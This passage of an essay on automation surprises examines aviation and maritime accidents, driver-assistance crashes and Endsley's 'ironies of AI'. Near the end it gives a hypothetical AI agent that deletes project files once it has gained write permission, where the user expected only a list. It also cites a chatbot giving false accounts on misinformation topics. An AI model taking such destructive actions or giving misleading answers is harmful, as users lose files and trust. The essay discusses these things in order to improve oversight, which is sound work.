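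It is difficult to choose when automation should alert the crew. Suppose a fuel leak adds 100 pounds of imbalance a minute and the autopilot can compensate for up to 4,000 pounds. An alarm at 90% of that limit sounds after 36 minutes and leaves the crew four minutes to respond. A message at 25%, or 1,000 pounds, leaves them half an hour, but harmless imbalances of that size will also trigger it. If one flight in 50 has a harmless imbalance and one in 100,000 has a leak, crews will get about 2,000 unnecessary messages for every useful one and will soon start ignoring them.

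These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Woods and Sarter reject single-threshold alarms, which tend to come too early or too late. They recommend feedback that escalates in stages, perhaps with a quiet indication at 25% and a sound only if the correction keeps growing. They also warn against adding an alert for each problem as it comes up. Every new sound competes with the others for the crew's attention, often when they are busiest, and the extra data may make it harder for pilots to tell what matters.

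Physical cues also have to stand out from whatever else is going on. An autopilot that moves the control wheel gives a cue to a pilot with a hand on it, but in Norman's examples the wheel moved slowly and the crews were attending to other things.

### When explaining more makes things worse

More information about the automation can also reduce an operator's understanding of everything else. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 Army aviators. The aviators performed the laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the set of simultaneous cockpit tasks that Festa and colleagues also used. Software estimated each aviator's workload, and automation could take over part of the work based on that estimate.

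Every aviator worked under all four combinations of two display types and two handoff types. The transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, while the opaque one did not. In a voluntary handoff, the aviator decided whether the automation took over, while in a forced handoff it took over regardless.

| | Effect on workload | Effect on situation awareness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
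| Transparent display instead of opaque | Higher | Worse comprehension and projection | No significant change |
| Voluntary handoff instead of forced | Depended on the display | Better comprehension across handoffs | Better-matched reliance, less needless checking |

Vogl and colleagues had expected transparency to reduce workload, but it increased workload (p = .002). Overall results were best with the opaque display and voluntary handoffs and worst with the transparent display and forced handoffs. They recommend opaque displays as the default, with explanations available on demand or in particular phases of flight.

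The result is a problem for the view that operators only need more explanation of the automation. People already had several tasks to do, and reading about the automation added another. The result is less of a problem for Norman, who wanted feedback that informs without intruding and complained that existing attempts irritated people as much as they informed them. The experiment compared one transparent display with one opaque one, and a shorter or better-timed explanation might have done better. The researchers also didn't compare how well the two displays help a pilot catch an unexpected mode change, which is when an explanation should be most valuable.

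Woods and Sarter also argue that seeing what automation is doing is not enough if the operator can only accept it or switch it off. They want operators to be able to redirect part of its work while it continues with the rest. The benefit of voluntary handoffs supports this argument. An aviator who must agree to a handoff before it happens has less control than Woods and Sarter want, but does know that the change is coming.

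## Five accidents read through both accounts

If loss of involvement caused an accident, we would expect that the operators had the information they needed and knew how to interpret it, but didn't look at it or think ahead. If the cause was mode confusion, their actions should make sense for a mode other than the active one. Investigation reports often contain enough detail to check which of these happened, although investigators write them knowing the outcome, which risks hindsight bias. The Bangalore and Strasbourg accidents fit mode confusion only in part.

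### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began with an antenna cable.

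The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's speed and heading. These estimates did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted seventeen miles over about 33 hours, an average of about half a knot, which nobody on the bridge would feel.

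The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and the letters SOL and DR on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The map on the console still showed the ship on its route. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for the mark, because its designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks. The installer could have connected the receiver to a loud external alarm but had not.

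The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded when the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate were more than 200 metres apart. It had usually sounded during earlier periods of poor reception, when the GPS position jumped around. This time the receiver was doing the same calculation as the autopilot from the same data, so the two agreed however far the ship drifted. In 1980, Wiener and a colleague had called this kind of reliance primary/backup inversion, in which people stop reading the main indication and wait for the backup to alert them. The NTSB saw the same habit in the crew who took off from Detroit without setting their flaps.

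The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they copied it from the same receiver. All of them testified that they had not seen the letters beside the coordinates, although they knew what the letters meant and had seen them before.

More signs appeared on the last evening.

| Time | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the buoy that marks the shipping lane | He takes it for that buoy, though glare stops him from seeing it; it was probably a buoy 15 miles away |
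| 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
| 21:45 | The captain asks about the next buoy | The second officer has not seen it but says he has |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veers sharply | The second officer takes over the steering; the ship grounds five minutes later |

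Sarter and Woods's account explains how the error began. The receiver changed mode without a command and gave weak feedback. The officers understood the labels, but their mental model was incomplete, probably because they did not know that the alarm they trusted could not detect this fault.

The NTSB attributed the missed signs to passive monitoring and described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop". This explanation is only partly convincing, because the officers plotted positions and the captain visited or telephoned the bridge several times during each watch to ask about progress. Their checks failed mainly because nearly all of them depended on one receiver. The chief officer's mistake also fits Endsley's point about expectations, since the radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he had predicted.

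A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, would have revealed the error. The chief officer said he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off its route, and the NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C was faulty. It concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

Neither account explains why the second officer gave the captain a false answer. He testified that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar had perhaps missed the buoy. His trust in the display may explain why he wasn't worried, but an honest answer would have given the captain a reason to check. A depth alarm could also have alerted the second officer perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, the harbour setting.

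### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana approached San Francisco in clear weather, flew too low and too slowly, and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the automation reached its final state in three steps:

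1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed to descend faster. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb instead.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The automatic throttles changed to HOLD, a mode in which they do not control speed.
3. He lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended quickly with its engines still at idle.

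None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, exactly the target, so a pilot who glanced at it would have seen the right number. But the speed was falling fast, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed only about 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon a landing that was not under control by 500 feet.

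Jacobsen reports in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* that the pilot flying, who was experienced but new to the 777, told investigators he thought the automatic throttles were "always working". The NTSB concluded that he had a faulty mental model of how the autopilot and throttles worked together. This is a clear case of mode confusion, because leaving the thrust levers alone would have been reasonable if the automatic throttles had been holding the speed.

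The throttles would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at the same time. The instructor was loosely following an informal Asiana practice of turning both off and then turning his own back on, but the two were never off together. The crew at Bangalore had almost the same problem in an Airbus 23 years earlier. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of staff slides, the 777's manuals did not mention this link between the flight directors and the throttles.

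Mode confusion explains why the engines were at idle, but not why three pilots let the speed keep falling. The speed was 110 knots, 27 below the target, when someone called out "speed" at 90 feet. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A pilot who believes the throttles will keep the speed up has less reason to check it, so the faulty mental model probably caused some of the inattention too. Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the crew's failure to detect the pilot's error was important for understanding the report's causal logic, though the official list of causes only implies it.

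Loss of manual skill fits the pilot flying better than passive monitoring does, because he was controlling the descent by hand. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more practice he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power, which is plausible but impossible to test.

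The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not start to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. In Endsley's model, this looks like a late decision by a crew that already knew about the problem. But at the rate the aircraft was descending, the delay was only five to nine seconds, so they may still have been working out what had happened.

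Asiana admitted that its crew had failed to watch the speed. It also argued, KQED reported, that the pilots had reasonably trusted the throttles and that the aircraft should have maintained its speed in HOLD. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this problem. The NTSB listed the crew's mistakes as the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation and its poor description in manuals and training as contributing factors. That ranking is partly a judgement about responsibility, because the accident probably would not have happened if the throttles had kept controlling the speed or if a pilot had been watching it.

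### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. It fell from its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet to the sea within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The French agency BEA reconstructed the accident in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the speed readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose. The captain was out of the cockpit, and the co-pilot flying the aircraft raised the nose.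 The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

The crew had both too little information and misleading information. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots did not mention it, and their displays did not show the angle of attack. Later, when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to cause the problem.

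Alain Bouillard, the chief investigator, said that the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall, according to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012). The BEA thought they had probably not recognised the original problem either, which was only a loss of reliable speed readings. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not identify the stall in time.

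Loss of involvement explains much of this. The co-pilots went from monitoring a cruise to flying by hand in turbulence. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reported that the disconnection startled them and that they had no training in flying manually at high altitude. The captain's position was worse because he had to understand the situation from the displays and two confused colleagues.

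But the stall warning was the kind of feedback that should help people who have been out of the loop. It was a loud warning of a specific danger, and nobody had to look for it. Norman argued for feedback that works like a spoken remark, but such feedback helps only if the operator believes it and has attention to spare for it. The BEA noted that the pilots had little experience of stall warnings, and that brief warnings at the start of the event could have seemed false.

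A mode error is also possible. In the normal mode, a pilot who pulls back hard gets as much climb as is safe, because the computers limit the angle of attack. In alternate law, the same movement can stall the aircraft. The BEA listed difficulty recognising and understanding the change to alternate law among the possible reasons the crew missed the stall. But there is no direct evidence that the co-pilot was counting on the protection, so mode confusion is much less certain here than at San Francisco.

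In *Final verdict on Air France 447*, Popham (2012) blamed both the pilots and the failure of the flight director. The BEA's narrower finding was that the flight director's bars, which disappeared and came back several times, may have led the pilots to believe they were making the right inputs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Bishoftu on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a software function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

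The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose, without pilot input. If the pilots used the switches on their control wheels to raise the nose, MCAS waited a few seconds and lowered it again. It took its data from a single sensor. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, judged this design inadequate, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

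The Lion Air pilots could see that something was moving the tail, because a wheel beside each pilot turns when the tail moves. The control column was also shaking, which warns of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Nothing connected these signs to MCAS or to the faulty sensor. The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains that an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft. The flight lasted about 13 minutes, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau. Even with more time, the pilots could not have remembered MCAS, because neither the flight manual nor their training included it.

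All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a surprise were present: the automation acted by itself, the pilots' mental model had a gap, and feedback was poor. The gap existed because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, not because the pilots were inexperienced or had forgotten it. In Endsley's classification, the information was unavailable, so blaming the crew for "losing" awareness they had never had would make no sense.

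However, pilots did not need a correct mental model of MCAS to stop it. On the previous flight, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and did not know its cause. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they followed a general procedure for unwanted tail movement, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and flew on to Jakarta. The KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) records that their entry in the technical log was incomplete, so nobody fixed the fault before the next flight.

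The KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including how the accident crew handled the aircraft, used checklists and communicated. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying that the crash would not have happened without all nine. His claim would be hard to prove for every factor, but the previous flight supports it for the crew's response.

The Ethiopian Airlines crash is different because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months earlier, according to the NTSB. The pilots switched off the tail motor, as the new instructions required, but they later switched it back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had only about six minutes from take-off to impact.

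Investigators still disagree about how much this matters. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), names the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and calls the system's activation unrecoverable. The NTSB replied that a crew following the procedures available at the time could have recovered, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported. The BEA also thought the Ethiopian report neglected shortcomings in the crew's actions, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).

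The NTSB is from Boeing's country and the EAIB from the airline's, so agreement from the BEA, which is from neither, adds some weight to the criticism of the crew. But a crew that has received written information may still be unable to use it while the control column is shaking and several alerts are active. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied failed to apply facts they could recite, even in a much calmer setting. A crew's chance of recovering doesn't excuse a design that let one bad sensor push the nose down repeatedly.

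### How the explanations compare

The following table shows the message that might have changed the outcome in each case, and whether the operators received it.

| Accident | Time available | Message needed | What the operators received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | About 33 hours | The position is only an estimate | One second of chirps and small letters in another room |
| Asiana 214 | Less than a minute from 500 feet | The throttles are not holding the speed | A HOLD label |
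| Air France 447 | Four and a half minutes | The aircraft has stalled | A stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds |
| Lion Air 610 | About 13 minutes | A false reading is making MCAS move the tail | Nothing that identified MCAS |
| Ethiopian 302 | About six minutes | A false reading is making MCAS move the tail | Instructions months earlier, but nothing in the cockpit that identified MCAS |

Mode confusion explains the most about the San Francisco accident, where the pilot's statement and his actions both point to a specific false belief. Loss of involvement explains the most about Air France 447, because the crew received the crucial message and could not use it. The two accounts explain different parts of the Royal Majesty's voyage. Weak feedback hid the mode change at the beginning, and at the end the officers discounted what the lookouts saw because they trusted the display.

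The designers' share of the fault also varies. Boeing withheld the existence of MCAS from the Lion Air crew. The 777's manuals described the throttles but left out a connection that could have saved the aircraft if the pilots had known about it. The ship's receiver showed its mode, but two manufacturers had made incompatible assumptions about how one device should signal to another that its data were bad. Better monitoring would have been most likely to help on the ship, where Loran-C gave the correct position throughout, and least likely to reveal the cause on Lion Air 610.

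More time did not reliably help. The ship's officers had more than a hundred times as long as any of the pilots, but they had no reason to use the extra time because everything on the console looked normal.

### What counts of accidents can show

Detailed cases show how confusion can cause an accident, but not how common such accidents are. Gawron counted 26 accidents between 1972 and 2013, or about one every 19 months. The count cannot show how often automation trouble leads to an accident, and it leaves out smaller operators, ships and the later 737 MAX crashes.

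A 1999 review by Ken Funk and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, including experiments and surveys as well as accident and incident reports. It ranked pilots' poor understanding of automation, and automation behaviour they could not see or explain, among the main problems. This agrees with Sarter and Woods's findings, but the sources are not fully independent, since experts who answer a survey have usually read about the same accidents. Such a ranking also favours problems that researchers have already studied heavily.

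Any count of accidents involving poor understanding of automation depends on how investigators describe each one. The EAIB attributes the Ethiopian crash mainly to a design failure, while the NTSB gives the crew's response a much larger role. Someone could therefore count the crash or leave it out, depending on which agency they followed.

Even a perfect count would not show whether automation does more harm than good, because it would leave out the accidents that automation prevents. The invented figures below describe two possible worlds.

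| Per 10 million flights | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with automation | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, accidents involving confusion about automation | 5 | 5 |
| Accidents on the same flights without automation | 30 | 7 |
| Effect of automation | 20 fewer | 3 more |

An investigator would find the same ten accidents in both worlds and could correctly report that half of them involved confusion about automation. Yet automation prevents 20 accidents in World A and adds three in World B. The two worlds differ only in the third row, which nobody can observe directly.

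Accident counts also omit crews who coped, such as the Lion Air crew who switched off the tail motor and the crews who lost their speed readings to ice before Air France 447 and landed safely. Observing ordinary flights, as the working group did with 9,165 of them, can show how often crews become confused and how often they recover, but not what would have happened without the automation. Accident rates from older, less automated aircraft are a poor guide to that, because engines, navigation aids and training improved over the same decades.

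## When operators are untrained or the system has learned its behaviour

The pilots in these accidents had trained on their aircraft, and each had a colleague beside them. A driver can buy a car that steers itself and use it the same evening with only an owner's manual. Engineers had also written down the rules that the aircraft's automation followed, even when the manuals left some of them out. Many newer systems, including the AI behind chatbots, learn their behaviour from data, so nobody has a complete set of rules to consult.

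### Who is steering the car?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when signalled to. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) notes that systems up to Level 3 are already on sale.

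A Level 2 system usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, with a function that steers within the lane. Braking, steering or accelerating may switch off one function, both or neither, depending on the make. A driver who brakes for a merging lorry may then loosen their grip, expecting the car to keep steering. If braking has switched off the steering function as well, the car may go straight on at the next bend. A car six feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has three feet to spare on each side. If it goes straight on at 60 miles an hour on a bend with a radius of 2,000 feet, it reaches the edge of its lane in about 1.2 seconds, which is less time than the A320 crew near Strasbourg had.

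In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 people about who would mainly control the speed and steering after a driver intervened. The researchers compared the answers for partial automation with the owner's manuals of nine car brands.

| Driver's action | Expect the driver to control speed | Expect the driver to steer | What the nine brands do |
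|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87% | 77% | All switch off speed control; five also switch off steering |
| Turns the wheel | 46% | 94% | None switches off speed control; five switch off steering |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 44% | About half leave speed control on |

The 46% who thought that turning the wheel would give them control of the speed were wrong about all nine brands. Such a driver might steer into an exit lane expecting the car to slow down, only to find it holding its motorway speed, much as Degani's cruise control did. About 23% expected the car to keep steering after they braked, which is wrong for five of the brands and could be more dangerous.

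The survey measures expectations better than it measures confusion while driving. Only 229 of the 838 people had used both functions, and the questions did not name a make of car. The word "mainly" is also ambiguous, because some systems only assist with steering while the driver keeps hold of the wheel. Yet on average, fewer than 3% chose "I don't know", even though the rest split almost evenly on some questions.

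Kim and colleagues recommend that manufacturers agree on consistent rules and give drivers clearer information. Consistent rules would help anyone who rents a car or changes brands. Answers to the questions about Level 3 give some support to the second recommendation. When the car signalled the driver to take over, more than 90% of respondents understood that the driver had to control everything, but when the driver had pressed the accelerator, only 41% thought the driver would have to steer.

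A driver can also know which functions are on and still be wrong about who has to watch the road. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which can look like permission to stop watching. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to stop watching until the system signals them to take over. Hands-free Level 2 driving and Level 3 driving feel much the same to the driver while nothing goes wrong.

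### What drivers learn from practice

Kim and colleagues cite three studies on real roads in which drivers were not sufficiently aware of which functions were active after a change, even though the display showed them. Researchers who tracked the eyes of Boeing 747 pilots found something similar. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed and interviewed drivers using different assistance systems, and saw mode confusion and other errors whatever the interface looked like. They traced much of this to drivers' preconceptions about the systems. A better display may correct these preconceptions slowly, or not at all if drivers see no reason to look at it.

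Some drivers do not even know which systems their car has, a problem that *Do I have it?* examines. The paper uses "mode confusion" for any mismatch between what drivers think their automation can do and what it can actually do. This is broader than Sarter and Woods's usage, so figures for mode confusion in cars and in cockpits may not measure the same thing.

Practice helped 737-300 pilots understand their automation, although it left gaps, but it may teach drivers to pay less attention. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist with 29 drivers. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to do something distracting or take both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did these things more in the second half of the trial than in the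 first, and the third was highly distracted throughout. With about ten people in each group, the size of the change is uncertain. Its direction fits the first step of the automation conundrum, since several uneventful weeks give a driver good reason to think that watching is unnecessary.

Design may be able to counteract this. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) studied cooperative steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Without it, nudging the wheel switches off the steering assistance, which discourages small corrections. At the time of the study, Ford and Nissan systems had cooperative steering, while those of Tesla and General Motors did not. The researchers surveyed 1,260 owners, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

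*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that most owners believed their car allowed cooperative steering, whether or not it did. Owners whose cars did allow it were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. If half the other owners said this, for example, roughly 26 to 30% of owners with cooperative steering would say it. The result supports the idea of leaving operators something to do, but it rests on what owners said they would do. They also chose their own cars, and more cautious drivers may prefer certain brands.

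*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation sometimes failed silently during overtaking, and the drivers had to act to avoid a crash. In one arrangement the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel, and in the other they traded control. Drivers whose steering conflicted more with the automation's felt less understood by the car. The researchers call for signals that show drivers what the automation is about to do. The experiment gives a reason for such signals, but it compared ways of dividing the steering and did not test whether the signals work.

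### Two crashes in hands-free mode

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 miles an hour hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. Both Mach-E drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's report on the crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), includes unusually detailed records of what the Mach-E driver in San Antonio was looking at.

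BlueCruise has a mode that requires hands on the wheel and, on certain mapped highways, a hands-free mode. Drivers must watch the road in both. If a driver accelerates past 80 miles an hour in the hands-free mode, the system switches to the hands-required mode by itself, which is an uncommanded mode change in Sarter and Woods's sense.

The San Antonio driver seems to have kept track of the modes. Data from earlier in the trip show two changes from hands-free to hands-required, each with a message to take the wheel. Both times he did so within two seconds. He also told police that BlueCruise was on when he crashed.

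In the last five seconds, however, he looked mostly at the central screen, where the car would have shown directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, while the car travelled almost 550 feet. The driver-monitoring camera gave no alert during that time, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

The alert comes after the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance ahead restarts the count. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 and repeat this for hours without an alert, while seeing the road only 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver got two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Two weeks later he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, since people judge their own SA poorly.

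A less visible rule may also have mattered. Above 65 miles an hour, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to prevent false alarms from signs and bridges, but the owner's manual does not specifically mention it. The rule applies in both BlueCruise modes, so knowing which mode is active would not alert a driver to it. The 64-knot rule for the 737-300's throttles was similar, but pilots had a label to read. Nobody knows whether this driver expected the car to brake, because he declined to speak to the investigators. Ford did not expect the separate emergency braking system to respond reliably in these conditions either.

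The NTSB named distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation as the probable cause. The gaze record is strong evidence that the driver was distracted, and that evidence is independent of the crash itself. The evidence for overreliance is weaker, because investigators inferred it from his failure to watch the road, and drivers also look at maps in cars without automation. Critics of complacency as an explanation would raise the same objection. Still, loss of involvement fits this crash much better than mode confusion does.

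The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation in general, because the driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was driving at 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. But BlueCruise allowed that speed, and its monitoring camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. According to Shepardson, Ford pointed to the driver's drinking in its reply and said it would seriously consider the recommendations, which include counting repeated short glances away from the road.

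The investigators concluded that the American regulator's data on such crashes are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

### Endsley's five ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument to systems that learn from data. She set out five ironies, each a reason people may fail to catch an AI system's mistakes.

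| Irony | Argument |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is still not very intelligent | It copes badly with situations unlike its training, so people have to make up for it |
| 2. The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Nobody can read its rules, and what users have learned goes out of date when it changes |
| 3. The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its faults | People pay more attention when they feel unsure, but AI can lower their SA without making them feel unsure |
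| 4. The more intelligent the AI, the harder its limits and biases are to see | Flaws in the training data stay hidden, and the AI's advice influences the person who should notice them |
| 5. The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its reliability | A fluent answer can omit the source, the date and any conflicting evidence |

The first is a judgement about the technology of 2023. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information and predict likely words, and she cited its website for the statement that it had no reasoning or creativity. That description is out of date for the strongest systems. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, start from AI agents that plan, use tools and revise their plans during long tasks. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, an undated slide from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), repeats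 that AI is "still not that intelligent" but offers no new evidence. The claim that AI still makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations is easier to defend, but it has to be checked for each system and task.

The other four ironies apply even to intelligent AI, as long as it sometimes fails and someone expects a person to notice. If the system improves until people rarely need to step in, the ironies may still be true but do less harm, as in the earlier comparison of failure rates and recovery rates.

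The second irony arises because learned systems are opaque and can change. Even developers often do not know which features of a situation a learned system is using, so users have to build a mental model from experience. Lou and colleagues argue that people can predict human colleagues without seeing inside their heads because shared norms and accountability constrain them in ways that do not bind an AI agent. Few engineers can easily follow a modern autopilot, but an engineer with enough time can look up why it levelled off, whereas a learned system may have no written rule to find. The changes are easier to deal with, because a company can remove much of that part of the problem by keeping the system fixed between announced updates and telling users what each update alters.

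For the third irony, Endsley cites a 2023 study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues. In the study, 46% believed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, improved their SA, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on Autopilot too much, and 15% reported letting their minds wander or driving while tired. Endsley sees the belief in better SA as "at direct odds" with the other reports. But the percentages do not measure SA, and because 46% and 45% add up to less than 100%, they do not on their own show that any driver reported both better SA and more complacency.

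Endsley also suggests how both reports could be true. With Autopilot on, a driver has more time to look around and may know more about the traffic at some moments, but less at others when attention drifts. Situation awareness then becomes more variable, and a driver who cannot tell when it is low will not know when to look harder. Endsley infers that AI makes this problem worse than older automation did.

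The fourth irony is that a reviewer who sees a system's recommendation may not judge the case independently. In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes a wrong recommendation in 10% of cases, and a reviewer who judges each case afresh catches 90% of those errors, so 1% of all cases go wrong. If seeing the recommendation first sways the reviewer, who then catches only half of the errors, the figure rises to 5%. This effect is well known. People tend to start from a recommendation and look for evidence that agrees with it. Older decision aids also had this effect, as with the pilots who followed bad advice about ice. A learned system adds a further difficulty because nobody may know which cases need closer checking.

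For the fifth, Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false accounts for 80 of 100 questions on known misinformation topics. The chatbot's maker has had years to change its behaviour since then. The test checked whether the answers were wrong, not whether readers believed them, so it supports only half of the argument. The other half is plausible, because people use sources and dates to judge information. A chatbot that links to its sources restores one of those cues, at least for readers who follow the links.

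### When there is no list of modes

Engineers can label an autopilot's modes because they wrote a separate rule for each. A neural network, the kind of learned system behind most modern AI, gets its behaviour from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training. The same numbers produce every response, and no part of them has to correspond to a state such as "holding altitude", so a label would have nothing definite to refer to. For the same reason, engineers cannot draw the complete state diagram they would need to search for mode confusion on paper.

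People still need to know what will make the same instruction produce a different result. Lou and colleagues call the combination of an agent's capabilities, constraints and objectives its regime, which is the closest equivalent to a mode. An agent's regime can change when its maker updates the model or its safety rules, when it gets access to another tool, or when it stores something about the user in memory. Suppose a worker tells an agent to "tidy up the project folder". If the agent can only read files, it lists the ones to delete, but if it has since been given permission to change files, it deletes them. A worker who has forgotten about the new permission and expects a list has made an error very like a mode error.

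A display could show a model's permissions, version and current instructions much as a cockpit shows modes. It is much harder to show whether the present situation resembles anything in the training data, although the model's behaviour may change sharply when it does not. Engineers defined the conditions under which an aircraft enters altitude capture, but a user who asks a model about an unusual case may trigger a change in behaviour under conditions that nobody has identified.

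Many learned systems also have ordinary modes set by their designers. For example, an agent might ask for approval before every purchase in one mode and buy things by itself in another. The lessons from cockpits apply directly to these modes. Designers should keep them few, show which one is active and avoid changing them without a command. The lessons apply only by analogy to the shifting behaviour of the learned part.

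### Showing what it is doing and explaining why

Endsley uses "transparency" to mean showing people in real time what an AI system is doing and what it will do next. Explanation means telling them why it did something or how it generally works. A car display that reads "no vehicle detected ahead" provides transparency. A coloured image that shows afterwards which parts of the camera picture led the car to that conclusion provides an explanation. Transparency can help a driver in the next few seconds, and explanation can improve the driver's mental model for later drives.

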